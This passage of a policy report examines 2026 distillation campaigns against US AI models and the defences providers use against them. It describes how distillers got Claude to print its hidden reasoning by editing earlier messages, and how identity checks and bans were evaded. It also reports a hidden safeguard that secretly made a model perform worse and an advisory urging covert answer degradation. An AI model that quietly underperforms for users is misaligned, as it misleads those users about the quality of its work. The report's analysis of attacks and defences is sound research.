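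CNAS also compared the finished models, and the Chinese ones appeared closer to the American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This could be because coding skills are easier to distil, but CNAS acknowledges that it could equally be because Chinese developers concentrated their limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

### What the accused have said

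The accused companies have said very little. Newswav's *Chinese AI firms accused of illicitly copying Claude model* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment on Anthropic's February accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that by 25 June Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the letter to senators. By 11 September, Moonshot had refused to comment on the September report. Companies facing possible sanctions have good legal reasons to say nothing, so their silence is not an admission.

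Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and described Anthropic's allegations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later.

The Chinese government has said more. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's planned summit in May 2026, its embassy in Washington denied the US accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. On 27 July, the commerce ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated). It also said many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and it accused Washington of a double standard.

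On 9 September, the day after the joint advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The same day, the commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li.

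These replies mostly defend distillation as a technique and do not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the more serious part of the accusation. The charge of a double standard is also weaker than it sounds in at least one important case. As 林 points out, DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow others to distil it, so an American company that does so has permission that Anthropic and OpenAI never gave DeepSeek.

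The most specific rebuttal came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Kratsios had made the White House's accusation about Fable 5 on 22 July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The next day, Xian wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. The commerce ministry made the same argument about timing four days later. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted Xian's post alongside AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

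This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used those answers to fine-tune a nearly finished model, because a lab can do that in days with a modest set of examples. The argument also depends on Moonshot having had no access to Fable before 1 July. It does not affect Anthropic's own accusation, which mainly concerns Opus and covers traffic from May onwards.

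## Blocking, bans, identity checks and altered outputs

Once a provider detects a distillation campaign, it can ban the accounts immediately or leave them open while it works out who controls them. It can also keep answering but make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic has described its measures in some detail. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions disabling accounts, possible legal action and defences that make Gemini's answers less useful as training data. OpenAI has publicly described little beyond blocking accounts and hiding reasoning traces.

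### Ban now or investigate first

Banning an account stops its traffic immediately, but according to Just Security, resellers took only hours to replace the accounts Anthropic banned in the February campaigns. A ban also warns the operator that the account has been detected. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting. For example, if it left 500 accounts open for two weeks, it could see which ones share payment cards, which switch models together and what their requests have in common, then close them all on the same day.

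The distiller keeps collecting exchanges during an investigation. At DeepSeek's July rate of about 860,000 a day, it would collect about 12 million in two weeks. One day's exchanges would outnumber the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, though an exchange that is only one step of a long coding session is less useful than a finished example.

The benefit of waiting to ban accounts depends on how much of the operation the eventual ban catches. If a campaign sends 500,000 exchanges a day and banning accounts as they turn up cuts that by a fifth, the distiller gets 36 million exchanges over 90 days. If the provider instead investigates for two weeks, imposes a ban that keeps the distiller out for a month, and then repeats the cycle, the total falls to about 15 million. But if the traffic quickly moves to another pool of accounts, as Alibaba's did, the distiller gets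 nearly 45 million, and the provider would have done better to ban accounts one by one.

Anthropic did not say how long its investigations take or whether it restricts suspicious accounts during them. Blocking some of those accounts' requests would limit the harm done in the meantime but would alert the operator. Altered outputs are appealing partly because secretly giving worse answers would not alert the operator.

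### What Anthropic's measures deny a distiller

The last column of the table is an inference from how each measure works.

| Measure | What the distiller loses | What it may still get |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | The answer | A hint about what triggered the block |
| Banning an account | Access through that account | A replacement account |
| Identity check | Cheap, anonymous accounts | Accounts in other people's names |
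| Summarised reasoning | Full reasoning traces | Answers and summaries |
| Preserved thinking | A way to make Claude print its hidden reasoning | Answers and summaries |
| Switching to a weaker model | Answers from the stronger model | Answers from the weaker one |

Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or seems to operate from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. These checks should be most expensive for campaigns that spread their traffic across many accounts, which a limit on requests per account would miss. If a usable identity cost $20, verifying the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay would cost more than $100,000, while verifying Zhipu's 273 accounts would cost less than $6,000. But Anthropic has to suspect an account before it asks for proof, and Google's investigators have found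 a script meant to get premium accounts through such checks automatically.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model to pass certain distillation requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This protects Fable's answers but still gives the distiller a strong model to learn from. Zhipu was collecting reasoning traces from Opus 4.8 that same month.

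### Preserved thinking

Summarising Claude's reasoning helps prevent distillation only if the full version stays hidden. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API sends that reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted form the customer cannot read, and the software returns it with the next message. However, distillers found they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it.

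Anthropic introduced a defence with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. According to Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning match those that produced it, and returns an error if they don't. Developers can choose to have the API remove the reasoning instead of returning an error, so that Claude answers without it.

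The check applies to all API accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. The rules also cover customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so this defence works even where Anthropic sees little of the traffic.

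The phased start left some gaps. Accounts from before the cut-off can still edit earlier messages on four of the six models, so they should be worth more to resellers. The list of covered models also omits Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which Alibaba and Zhipu had targeted. Anthropic says it separately restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards.

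On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Claude can read earlier reasoning only if it comes from the same account or a linked one. This makes a ban more disruptive, because a distiller who has saved thousands of encrypted traces but not yet extracted their contents can't simply move them to a new account.

The check can also affect honest developers. Many coding agents summarise the earlier parts of a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools midway, and any of these changes can trigger it. Anthropic offers its own tools for common cases. It also warns that removing the reasoning can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, and advises developers to do this only temporarily.

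### Worse answers without warning

In their joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that providers alter their responses to suspected distillers without telling them. According to SecureWorld, the options include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The agencies argue that distillers who know about a change can find a way around it. They also recommend that providers tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

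The Next Web objects that the agencies are advising companies to degrade service for users without proof that they did anything wrong. As with Google's defence, a wrongly flagged customer would get worse answers without knowing it and so, unlike a banned customer, would not know to complain.

Even an accurate classifier could affect many honest users, because distillation is a small part of all traffic. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, two million of them from distillers. If its classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, the provider will alter its answers to 1.8 million requests from distillers and about a million from honest users.

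The agencies' argument explains why secrecy is useful to a provider but does not answer this objection. Anthropic had offered a better reply in June 2026, when it defended a secret safeguard against using Fable 5 to help develop leading AI models. The safeguard made Fable less effective at such work, for example at building pre-training systems, without telling the user when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. It did not cover distillation attempts, because Fable responded to those by visibly switching to another model.

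The policy caused an outcry. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes the writer Dean W. Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade performance on research without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and made the safeguard visible. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and produce very few false positives. Willison reproduces this statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

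If Anthropic is right, secrecy can reduce the number of customers harmed, though each of those customers is worse off because they don't know. Anthropic nevertheless decided that secrecy was "the wrong tradeoff", three months before the agencies recommended much the same approach for distillation. Secretly altering outputs is easier to justify for accounts opened with stolen cards, because the account holders have no right to the service. But resellers and relays also pass on questions from people who think they are using a legitimate product, and those people would get the worse answers too.

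Public evidence of mistakes mostly concerns refused or rerouted requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of switching to Opus 4.8 was 100 per cent. Fable had safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as well as distillation, so these figures do not measure how often the distillation classifier was wrong. However, they show that professional testers can look suspicious. If a provider secretly altered its answers to such testers, they could unknowingly publish scores for a weaker version of the model.

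Wrongful bans are harder to assess. Anthropic did not report how many customers appealed bans or how many it reinstated in the distillation section of its September report. An appeal total could also mislead, because a reseller who loses 5,000 accounts may appeal for some of them, while an honest customer may move to a competitor without appealing.

### Output defences against distillers who adapt

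Researchers have tested whether altering a teacher model's reasoning prevents a student model from learning from it. Savani and colleagues introduced one leading method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), in 2025. As the teacher writes, ADS steers it away from words that would help a small stand-in student improve. The provider doesn't need to know which model the distiller is training, as long as the stand-in learns in a similar way.

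A distiller can respond by using the data more selectively. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and two other institutions, compared two student models trained on the same altered reasoning. The passive student weighted every example equally, while the adaptive student gave more weight to examples that seemed most likely to improve its performance. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

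| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS reduced the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, so reweighting undid more than three-quarters of the protection. The defence would also make the service worse for honest users, because the teacher lost 5 points and took almost three times as long to answer. On MATH, a harder set of problems, both defences cut the passive student's accuracy from 15 to 9 per cent, but the adaptive student still reached 13 per cent.

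Product-of-Experts is a cheaper defence that Allouah and colleagues designed themselves. It combines the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small stand-in student, using the formula

*p*(word) ∝ *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(word)<sup>1−γ</sup> × *p*<sub>student</sub>(word)<sup>γ</sup>,

where γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose there are two possible next words. The teacher gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the small model gives them 10 and 90. At γ = 0.65, the value behind the GSM8K results in the table, the defended teacher writes its own preferred word only 28 per cent of the time. The defence thus holds back the choices that the teacher makes much more confidently than a weaker model would, which are plausibly the ones worth learning. It also left the reasoning more readable than ADS did.

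The adaptive student's results are a lower bound on what a distiller could recover. The student only reweighted the examples it already had, while a real lab could also ask new questions, choose them more carefully or rewrite the answers. The experiments used only maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a leading model that writes software.

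Allouah and colleagues also trained students on the reasoning summaries that commercial models show their users, and even passive students gained some ability. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. Summarising therefore reduces what a distiller gets, but Anthropic and Google cannot assume it removes everything useful.

A defence's success also depends on how much the distiller can spend and which features the API offers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that sending more requests recovered most of what the weaker settings of ADS had taken away. Giving the distiller one more way to supply input to the model nearly cancelled the defence over a range of settings. The paper recommends retesting a defence whenever the provider changes its API. Its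 result also supports the approach behind preserved thinking, which restricts what customers can do with the API without changing Claude's answers.

Altered reasoning can be easy to spot. In one example from *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), ADS produced reasoning that mixed languages and contained malformed fragments, though a defended model can still reach the right answer. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that a distiller can filter out such text or request another answer. They instead remove sentences that strongly influence the model's conclusion but whose content also appears elsewhere, so that a reader can still follow the reasoning.

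Some defences have done better. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote the teacher model's reasoning traces. When a distiller paraphrased the rewritten traces to clean them up, the student model learned even less, because paraphrasing further damaged the traces' structure. The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) mixes writing styles, much like the stylistic variation the agencies recommend, and also survived paraphrasing. But paraphrasing with an older tool is a fairly weak test, because a distiller can use a modern language model. Allouah and colleagues also tested trace rewriting and found that it could make the reasoning considerably worse for readers.

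This research suggests that altered outputs can make distillation less efficient but won't reliably stop a capable lab. Ma and colleagues' method may be more useful for producing evidence, because it can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student model picks up in training. The watermark remained detectable after filtering, paraphrasing and an attack designed to remove it. A provider that found its watermark in a rival's model would have evidence that the rival trained on its outputs. Most of the public cases lack such evidence.

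### Sharing between companies

No provider sees a whole campaign when the distiller divides its requests among several companies. The Frontier Model Forum has begun to help its members share information, according to CNAS, but legal uncertainty slows this work. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and a shared list of banned customers could look like an agreement to refuse them service. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear whether that covers routine sharing across an industry.

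Companies have clearer antitrust protection when they share information about ordinary cyberattacks than when they share it about distillation. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information should not raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law added an exemption. These rules don't clearly cover distillation because it abuses a commercial service without malware or a break-in. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue similar guidance for distillation, limited to sharing signals such as account details, network addresses and patterns of behaviour.

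CNAS also proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from text. If Anthropic and OpenAI both received prompts built on the same template, they could spot the connection from similar hashes without showing each other their customers' prompts. Technology companies already use such a system to find copies of terrorist material. The proposed database would work well for a fixed instruction like Alibaba's, but poorly for Moonshot's relay, whose customers all wrote their own questions.

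The Forum's incomplete membership is another limit. Elon Musk's company xAI did not belong when CNAS published its report in June 2026, although the agencies later listed xAI's Grok models among the targets. CNAS also proposes admitting routing services such as OpenRouter, which can link requests to customers whom the model's provider cannot identify.

Companies can still cooperate case by case. Anthropic said it worked with other AI labs to disrupt the fake dating apps, which used several companies' models. But this cooperation usually starts after one company has investigated, whereas a shared database could reveal a campaign that looks too small for any single company to investigate.

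### Lawsuits, sanctions and H.R. 8283

Google warns that distillers may face legal action, but it is unclear which law a provider would use. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, argues that copyright, patent and trade secret law all fit distillation poorly. Trade secret law, for example, requires reasonable efforts to keep information secret, and providers give ordinary answers to anyone who asks. Hidden reasoning traces might be easier to protect because providers take steps to conceal them. Fraudulent accounts offer a simpler basis for a case. Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit against resellers, for example, was over stolen Azure credentials. According to Just Security, criminal charges are also possible but would be difficult to enforce against people in China.

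Just Security found after the February 2026 disclosures that successful distillers had faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. It proposed first adding the distillers' labs to the Entity List, then issuing an executive order allowing sanctions on individual engineers and proxy operators and a ban on renting American computing power to the labs. If distillation continued, the government would cut the labs off from the US financial system. Just Security acknowledged that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, on which the United States depends.

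Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would achieve little by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic counted more than 3.4 million exchanges from the company in June and July 2026. The listing may not cover access through an API. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed to avoid the restrictions. A rule that would automatically extend the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries was suspended until November 2026 under a trade truce.

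Congress has considered going further with the April sanctions bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously, but it was still a proposal when CNAS published its report on 2 June 2026.

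## What outsiders can infer about effectiveness

An effective programme against distillation would detect most distillation traffic and wrongly flag few honest customers. It would act before a campaign had collected much data, and banned distillers would take weeks to return instead of hours. Each answer would cost distillers more, and the data they still got would be less useful for training. Providers have published something about all six measures, but rarely enough for an outsider to tell how well their programmes work.

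Anthropic made the most direct claim of success in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post of 12 October. It wrote that "early evidence" suggests its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. 许's summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. Anthropic also put its new classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, the first error rate any provider had published for a distillation classifier.

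| Measure | Disclosures that bear on it | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| High recall | Anthropic's exchange counts; Google's 100,000 prompts | A minimum amount of distillation, but not the share found |
| Few false positives | Anthropic's rate of below 0.1 per cent | Mistakes are rare, but not what share of flags are mistakes |
| Short time to detection | Anthropic's bans within two hours; Google's "real time" claim | The best cases, but not the typical one |
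| Slow return after bans | Alibaba's move to a second pool of accounts | A quick return in one case |
| Higher cost to the distiller | Anthropic's identity checks and charges for blocked requests | Some added cost, but not how much |
| Less useful data taken | Anthropic's 90 to 99 per cent fall; its tests of summarised reasoning | A probable reduction at Anthropic, but not elsewhere |

The two-hour figure would be impressive if it were typical. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent 857 requests, or about one every 100 seconds, so a ban after two hours would have stopped it at about 72. But "some" accounts could mean a handful out of tens of thousands. The median time to a ban would be much more informative.

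### Counts and recall

Outsiders can't calculate recall, the share of a campaign's exchanges that a provider detected, from the published count alone. Suppose Anthropic detected 90 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges. The 151 million in its September 2026 report would then imply a total of about 168 million, so Anthropic would have missed 17 million. If it detected only 30 per cent, the total would be about 503 million and it would have missed 352 million. The published count would be the same in both cases. Calculating recall also requires the total, which even the provider doesn't know unless it has detected every exchange.

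A rising count is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges in February and roughly 190 million in September. The hypothetical figures below show two ways a provider's quarterly count could rise eightfold.

| | First quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Better detection** | | |
| Actual exchanges | 200 million | 200 million |
| Recall | 10% | 80% |
| Reported count | 20 million | 160 million |
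| **Failing deterrence** | | |
| Actual exchanges | 40 million | 320 million |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| Reported count | 20 million | 160 million |

In Anthropic's case, there is some evidence for both better detection and more distillation. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers between the two reports, which should have increased the share of distillation it detects. In February, it also described the campaigns as "growing in intensity and sophistication", although it published no earlier count for comparison. A falling count would be ambiguous too, because distillers might have given up or become better at hiding.

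Adding the counts together creates further problems. In October 2026, SCSP published a headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, which appears to combine the 16 million Anthropic reported in February with the 28.8 million attributed to Alibaba in June. SCSP noted that the separate company figures add up to 45.35 million, a small difference that probably comes from rounding. A much bigger problem is that the total leaves out the September report, which attributes more than three times as many exchanges to Alibaba alone.

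### How often a flag is right

A low false positive rate can still produce many wrong flags when fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

| False positive rate | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,750 | 99,750 | 19% |
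| 0.1% | 23,750 | 9,975 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 23,750 | about 1,000 | 96% |

At a 1 per cent false positive rate, more than four in five flags are wrong, because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 399 to one. So many wrong flags would be disastrous if the provider automatically banned every flagged account, but might be acceptable if a flag only led to a closer look. A second, independent check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest accounts would reduce the 99,750 wrong flags to about 1,000.

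Anthropic's reported false-positive rate of below 0.1 per cent is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of its flags are correct, which also depends on how common distillation is in the traffic the classifier examines. The source does not say whether the rate applies to requests, conversations or accounts, or how Anthropic decided which flags were mistakes.

Anthropic has published fuller results for a different system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures concern misuse in general, so they don't measure how well Anthropic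 detects distillation, but they show that a provider can publish both a detection rate and a false positive rate.

The 78 per cent is also measured against another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, so it is not true recall. If that classifier caught 80 per cent of harmful conversations, self-assessment would have caught about 62 per cent of them, plus any it caught that the classifier missed. It probably did catch some of those, because Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

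### Networks that neither provider found

Two providers could compare their lists of proxy networks to estimate how many networks both had missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, tagging and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch has tags.

In this illustration, provider A finds 40 networks and provider B finds 30, with 20 on both lists. A found 20 of B's 30, which suggests that A finds about two-thirds of all networks. If A's 40 networks are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60:

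*N* = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the providers have found 50 different networks, so the estimate is that ten remain undetected.

The method assumes that a network on A's list is no more likely than any other to be on B's. This assumption fails when the providers share intelligence. Suppose A told B about ten of the 20 networks on both lists, and B would not have found those ten alone. B's own work then produced 20 networks, ten of which A had also found, and the estimate becomes (40 × 20) ÷ 10 = 80. The tips increased the overlap and made both providers look better at finding networks than they were.

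The original estimate of 60 could be too low even without sharing. A network with 20,000 accounts is easier for both providers to notice than one with 50, so large networks tend to appear on both lists and small ones on neither. But if some resellers offer only Claude and others only GPT, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

Outsiders cannot currently make this calculation because no provider has published such a list. Providers could make it privately, but they would need to record whether each discovery came from their own work or from a tip. Anthropic has been sharing technical indicators since at least February 2026, so simply comparing lists now would probably underestimate the total.

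### A fall at one provider

Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99 per cent fall covers only reasoning tokens. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was now 10 to 100 times lower. But according to the summary attached to the post, Anthropic has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 per cent. The two measures could differ considerably, because a distiller who no longer gets Claude's hidden reasoning can still collect answers, summaries and grades.

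The size of the measured fall also depends on what Anthropic can detect. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, of which Anthropic detected 80 billion. They then switch partly to a technique it doesn't recognise and extract 50 billion a month, of which it detects 4 billion. Anthropic would measure a 95 per cent fall, but the real fall would be 50 per cent.

At least part of the fall is probably real, because preserved thinking can protect Claude's reasoning from distillers Anthropic has not identified. This check, which stops customers from editing what came before the reasoning, applies whether or not a classifier suspects the customer. But it did not initially cover older accounts on most models, and Anthropic called its own evidence early.

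Even a real fall at Anthropic need not mean that distillation fell overall. The table uses invented monthly figures for two providers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 100 million exchanges | 10 million | −90% |
| Provider B | 20 million exchanges | 90 million | +350% |
| Total | 120 million exchanges | 100 million | −17% |

A provider could truthfully report a 90 per cent fall in distillation traffic even if most of that traffic had only moved to other providers. The automatic route-switching that the NSA, CISA and FBI described makes such a move easy. Zhipu's change of target after it failed to distil Fable fits this pattern, as does the reported shift to Gemini 4.

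Displacement can still be a partial success. The distiller gets less for its money if its second choice is weaker, more expensive or worse at the task. Provider A has also protected its own model, which is what it can control. But only figures from both providers, covering the same months and counting the same thing, would show whether the total amount of distillation had changed.

### How much data is enough

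Anthropic says its own experiments showed that a lab can make real gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the amount of traffic that still gets through matters more than the share a provider blocks. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges would be enough.

Cutting the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba by 90 per cent would leave about 15 million over three months, and a 99 per cent cut would leave about 1.5 million. Even the smaller number would still be more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, and comparable to a typical fine-tuning dataset, which Nathan Lambert puts at around a million prompts in *How distillation is used today*.

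At 30 exchanges per coding task, however, 15 million exchanges would cover about 500,000 tasks, and 1.5 million would cover only 50,000. The high end of Anthropic's range could therefore yield a useful training set and the low end a fairly small one, at least over three months.

Epoch AI's measurements support the claim that a modest amount of data can help a lot, but they do not show that it would help every lab equally. If a Chinese lab's latest model already reasons well, it would probably gain less from the same number of examples than the small Qwen models in that study did. Epoch AI also warns that developers may optimise distilled models for particular benchmarks, and that these models may then do worse in general use. Test scores can therefore exaggerate what a distiller gained.

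The quality of the data distillers collect matters as well as the quantity. According to 许, Anthropic found that a model distilled from Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while one distilled from summarised reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Summaries made the data less useful in this test, but how much protection they gave depends on the student model's score before distillation, which 许 does not report. Summaries would have delivered well over half of the gain from full reasoning if the student started at 60 per cent, but only about a sixth if it started at 70 per cent.

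These experiments may also become outdated quickly. CNAS notes that using an American model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a very different effect from using it to grade problems that take 10 million. A few thousand grades for the harder problems might be more useful than millions of ordinary answers.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Anthropic's February post combined its figures with a call for rapid, coordinated action by industry and policymakers. Large counts help to justify that call and the export controls on advanced chips that Anthropic wants. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, notes that leading AI firms in general have argued for stronger controls. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in large counts, since Chinese models compete with American ones partly on price, and customers may think less of a rival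 they believe is a copy.

Lambert worries in Interconnects that the resulting policies could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain. A broad crackdown might make it risky for Western academics and small companies to use open Chinese models. These concerns give outsiders a reason to ask for the definitions and dates behind Anthropic's counts, especially when a large number appears in a letter to lawmakers, but they don't mean that the counts are false.

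By October, Anthropic also had an interest in showing that defences work. 许 reports that it wanted to persuade other developers and platforms to build their own, because attackers could otherwise move to models with weaker protection. The threat can be serious even if the defences are good, but a company benefits from reporting many attacks when it wants government help, and from reporting a large fall in them when it wants others to copy its methods.

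Labs can also have a financial reason not to detect distillation. Anthropic said that distillers are paying customers and that doing nothing is often easier. It also said it had given up meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens, by refusing their traffic. That token count is plausible, because the 190 million exchanges in the September report would come to about 2 to 5 trillion tokens at Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

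CNAS argues instead that, for an AI developer, the harm from helping a competitor outweighs the revenue. This may be true of the developer as a whole but less true of a sales team with a quarterly target, and it does not apply to cloud companies that sell many developers' models. A provider that reports no campaigns may therefore have few distillers, or it may not have looked very hard for them.

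Providers also have sound reasons to withhold some information, since detailed recall figures, like detailed detection methods, could guide distillers. A distiller who learned that a provider caught 90 per cent of campaigns on its own API but 20 per cent on a cloud platform would choose the cloud platform. Publishing one overall figure after a delay of several months would be much safer, though distillers could still use it to pick the provider with the worst result. A confidential report to an auditor would avoid this problem.

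### Prices in the grey market

Outsiders can track resellers' prices and uptime without a provider's help. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that resellers known as transfer stations typically sold tokens for 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Qian also describes public lists that rank the stations by current price and uptime. If bans and identity checks were hurting the stations badly, they would probably charge more and go offline more often.

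The low prices in May suggest that enforcement had not yet made access expensive. Anthropic had only begun asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April, so the full effect of those checks may not have appeared yet. Qian found that resellers could pay people in poorer countries to pass them. On a related black market, iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin had sold for under $30.

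Price is an imperfect measure, though, because a cheap token may come from a different model than the one advertised. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, which found that many of the proxies had secretly substituted other models. A model that one proxy sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84 per cent for Gemini 2.5 through the official API. A lab that bought data this way could distil the wrong model.

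Bans that make proxies change accounts frequently could also make each task more expensive, even if the advertised price per token stayed the same. Providers charge much less for context they have recently processed and stored, but a customer loses that discount when the proxy moves the conversation to a new account.

A better index would track the cost of completing a fixed task with the model the customer chose. Suppose a station charges 10 per cent of the official price, uses three times as many tokens as necessary, and sends only half of its requests to that model. Each genuine result would then cost 60 per cent of the official price, six times the advertised price.

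Low prices may reflect strong demand from distillers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that stations offer cheap access mainly to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from selling logs of those customers' conversations. If labs stopped buying the logs, stations might have to charge more. A price rise could therefore mean that distillation had fallen, that bans had become more effective, or both.

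Regular price checks before and after a change in enforcement would help to separate these explanations. For example, preserved thinking does not fully cover API accounts opened before 31 August 2026. If it hinders distillers, those accounts should sell for more than newer ones with the same balance. Qian has surveyed the market twice, the first time in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, but two surveys a year apart are too few to measure the effect of a particular ban or safeguard.

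Other outside measures have similar limits:

- **Relay software.** CNAS scanned the internet for two programs that transfer stations commonly use and found unusually high concentrations in Hong Kong and Singapore. Repeating the scan would show whether the number of installations was falling, but not how much traffic each one carried.
- **National usage.** Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, according to Qian. A sharp fall after a wave of bans would suggest that resellers had lost access, or that they had moved their servers.
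- **Leaked datasets.** Qian found several collections of reasoning from Opus 4.6 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with no clear source. If such collections stopped appearing for newer models, it would suggest that hidden reasoning had become harder to obtain. Labs have little reason to publish their best data, however.
- **Model performance.** On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index that SCSP uses, Fable 5 stands at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. That gap of 5 points is smaller than the 9 points between the best US and Chinese models in November 2025, but engineering progress could have narrowed it as easily as distillation.

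### Audits and standard reports

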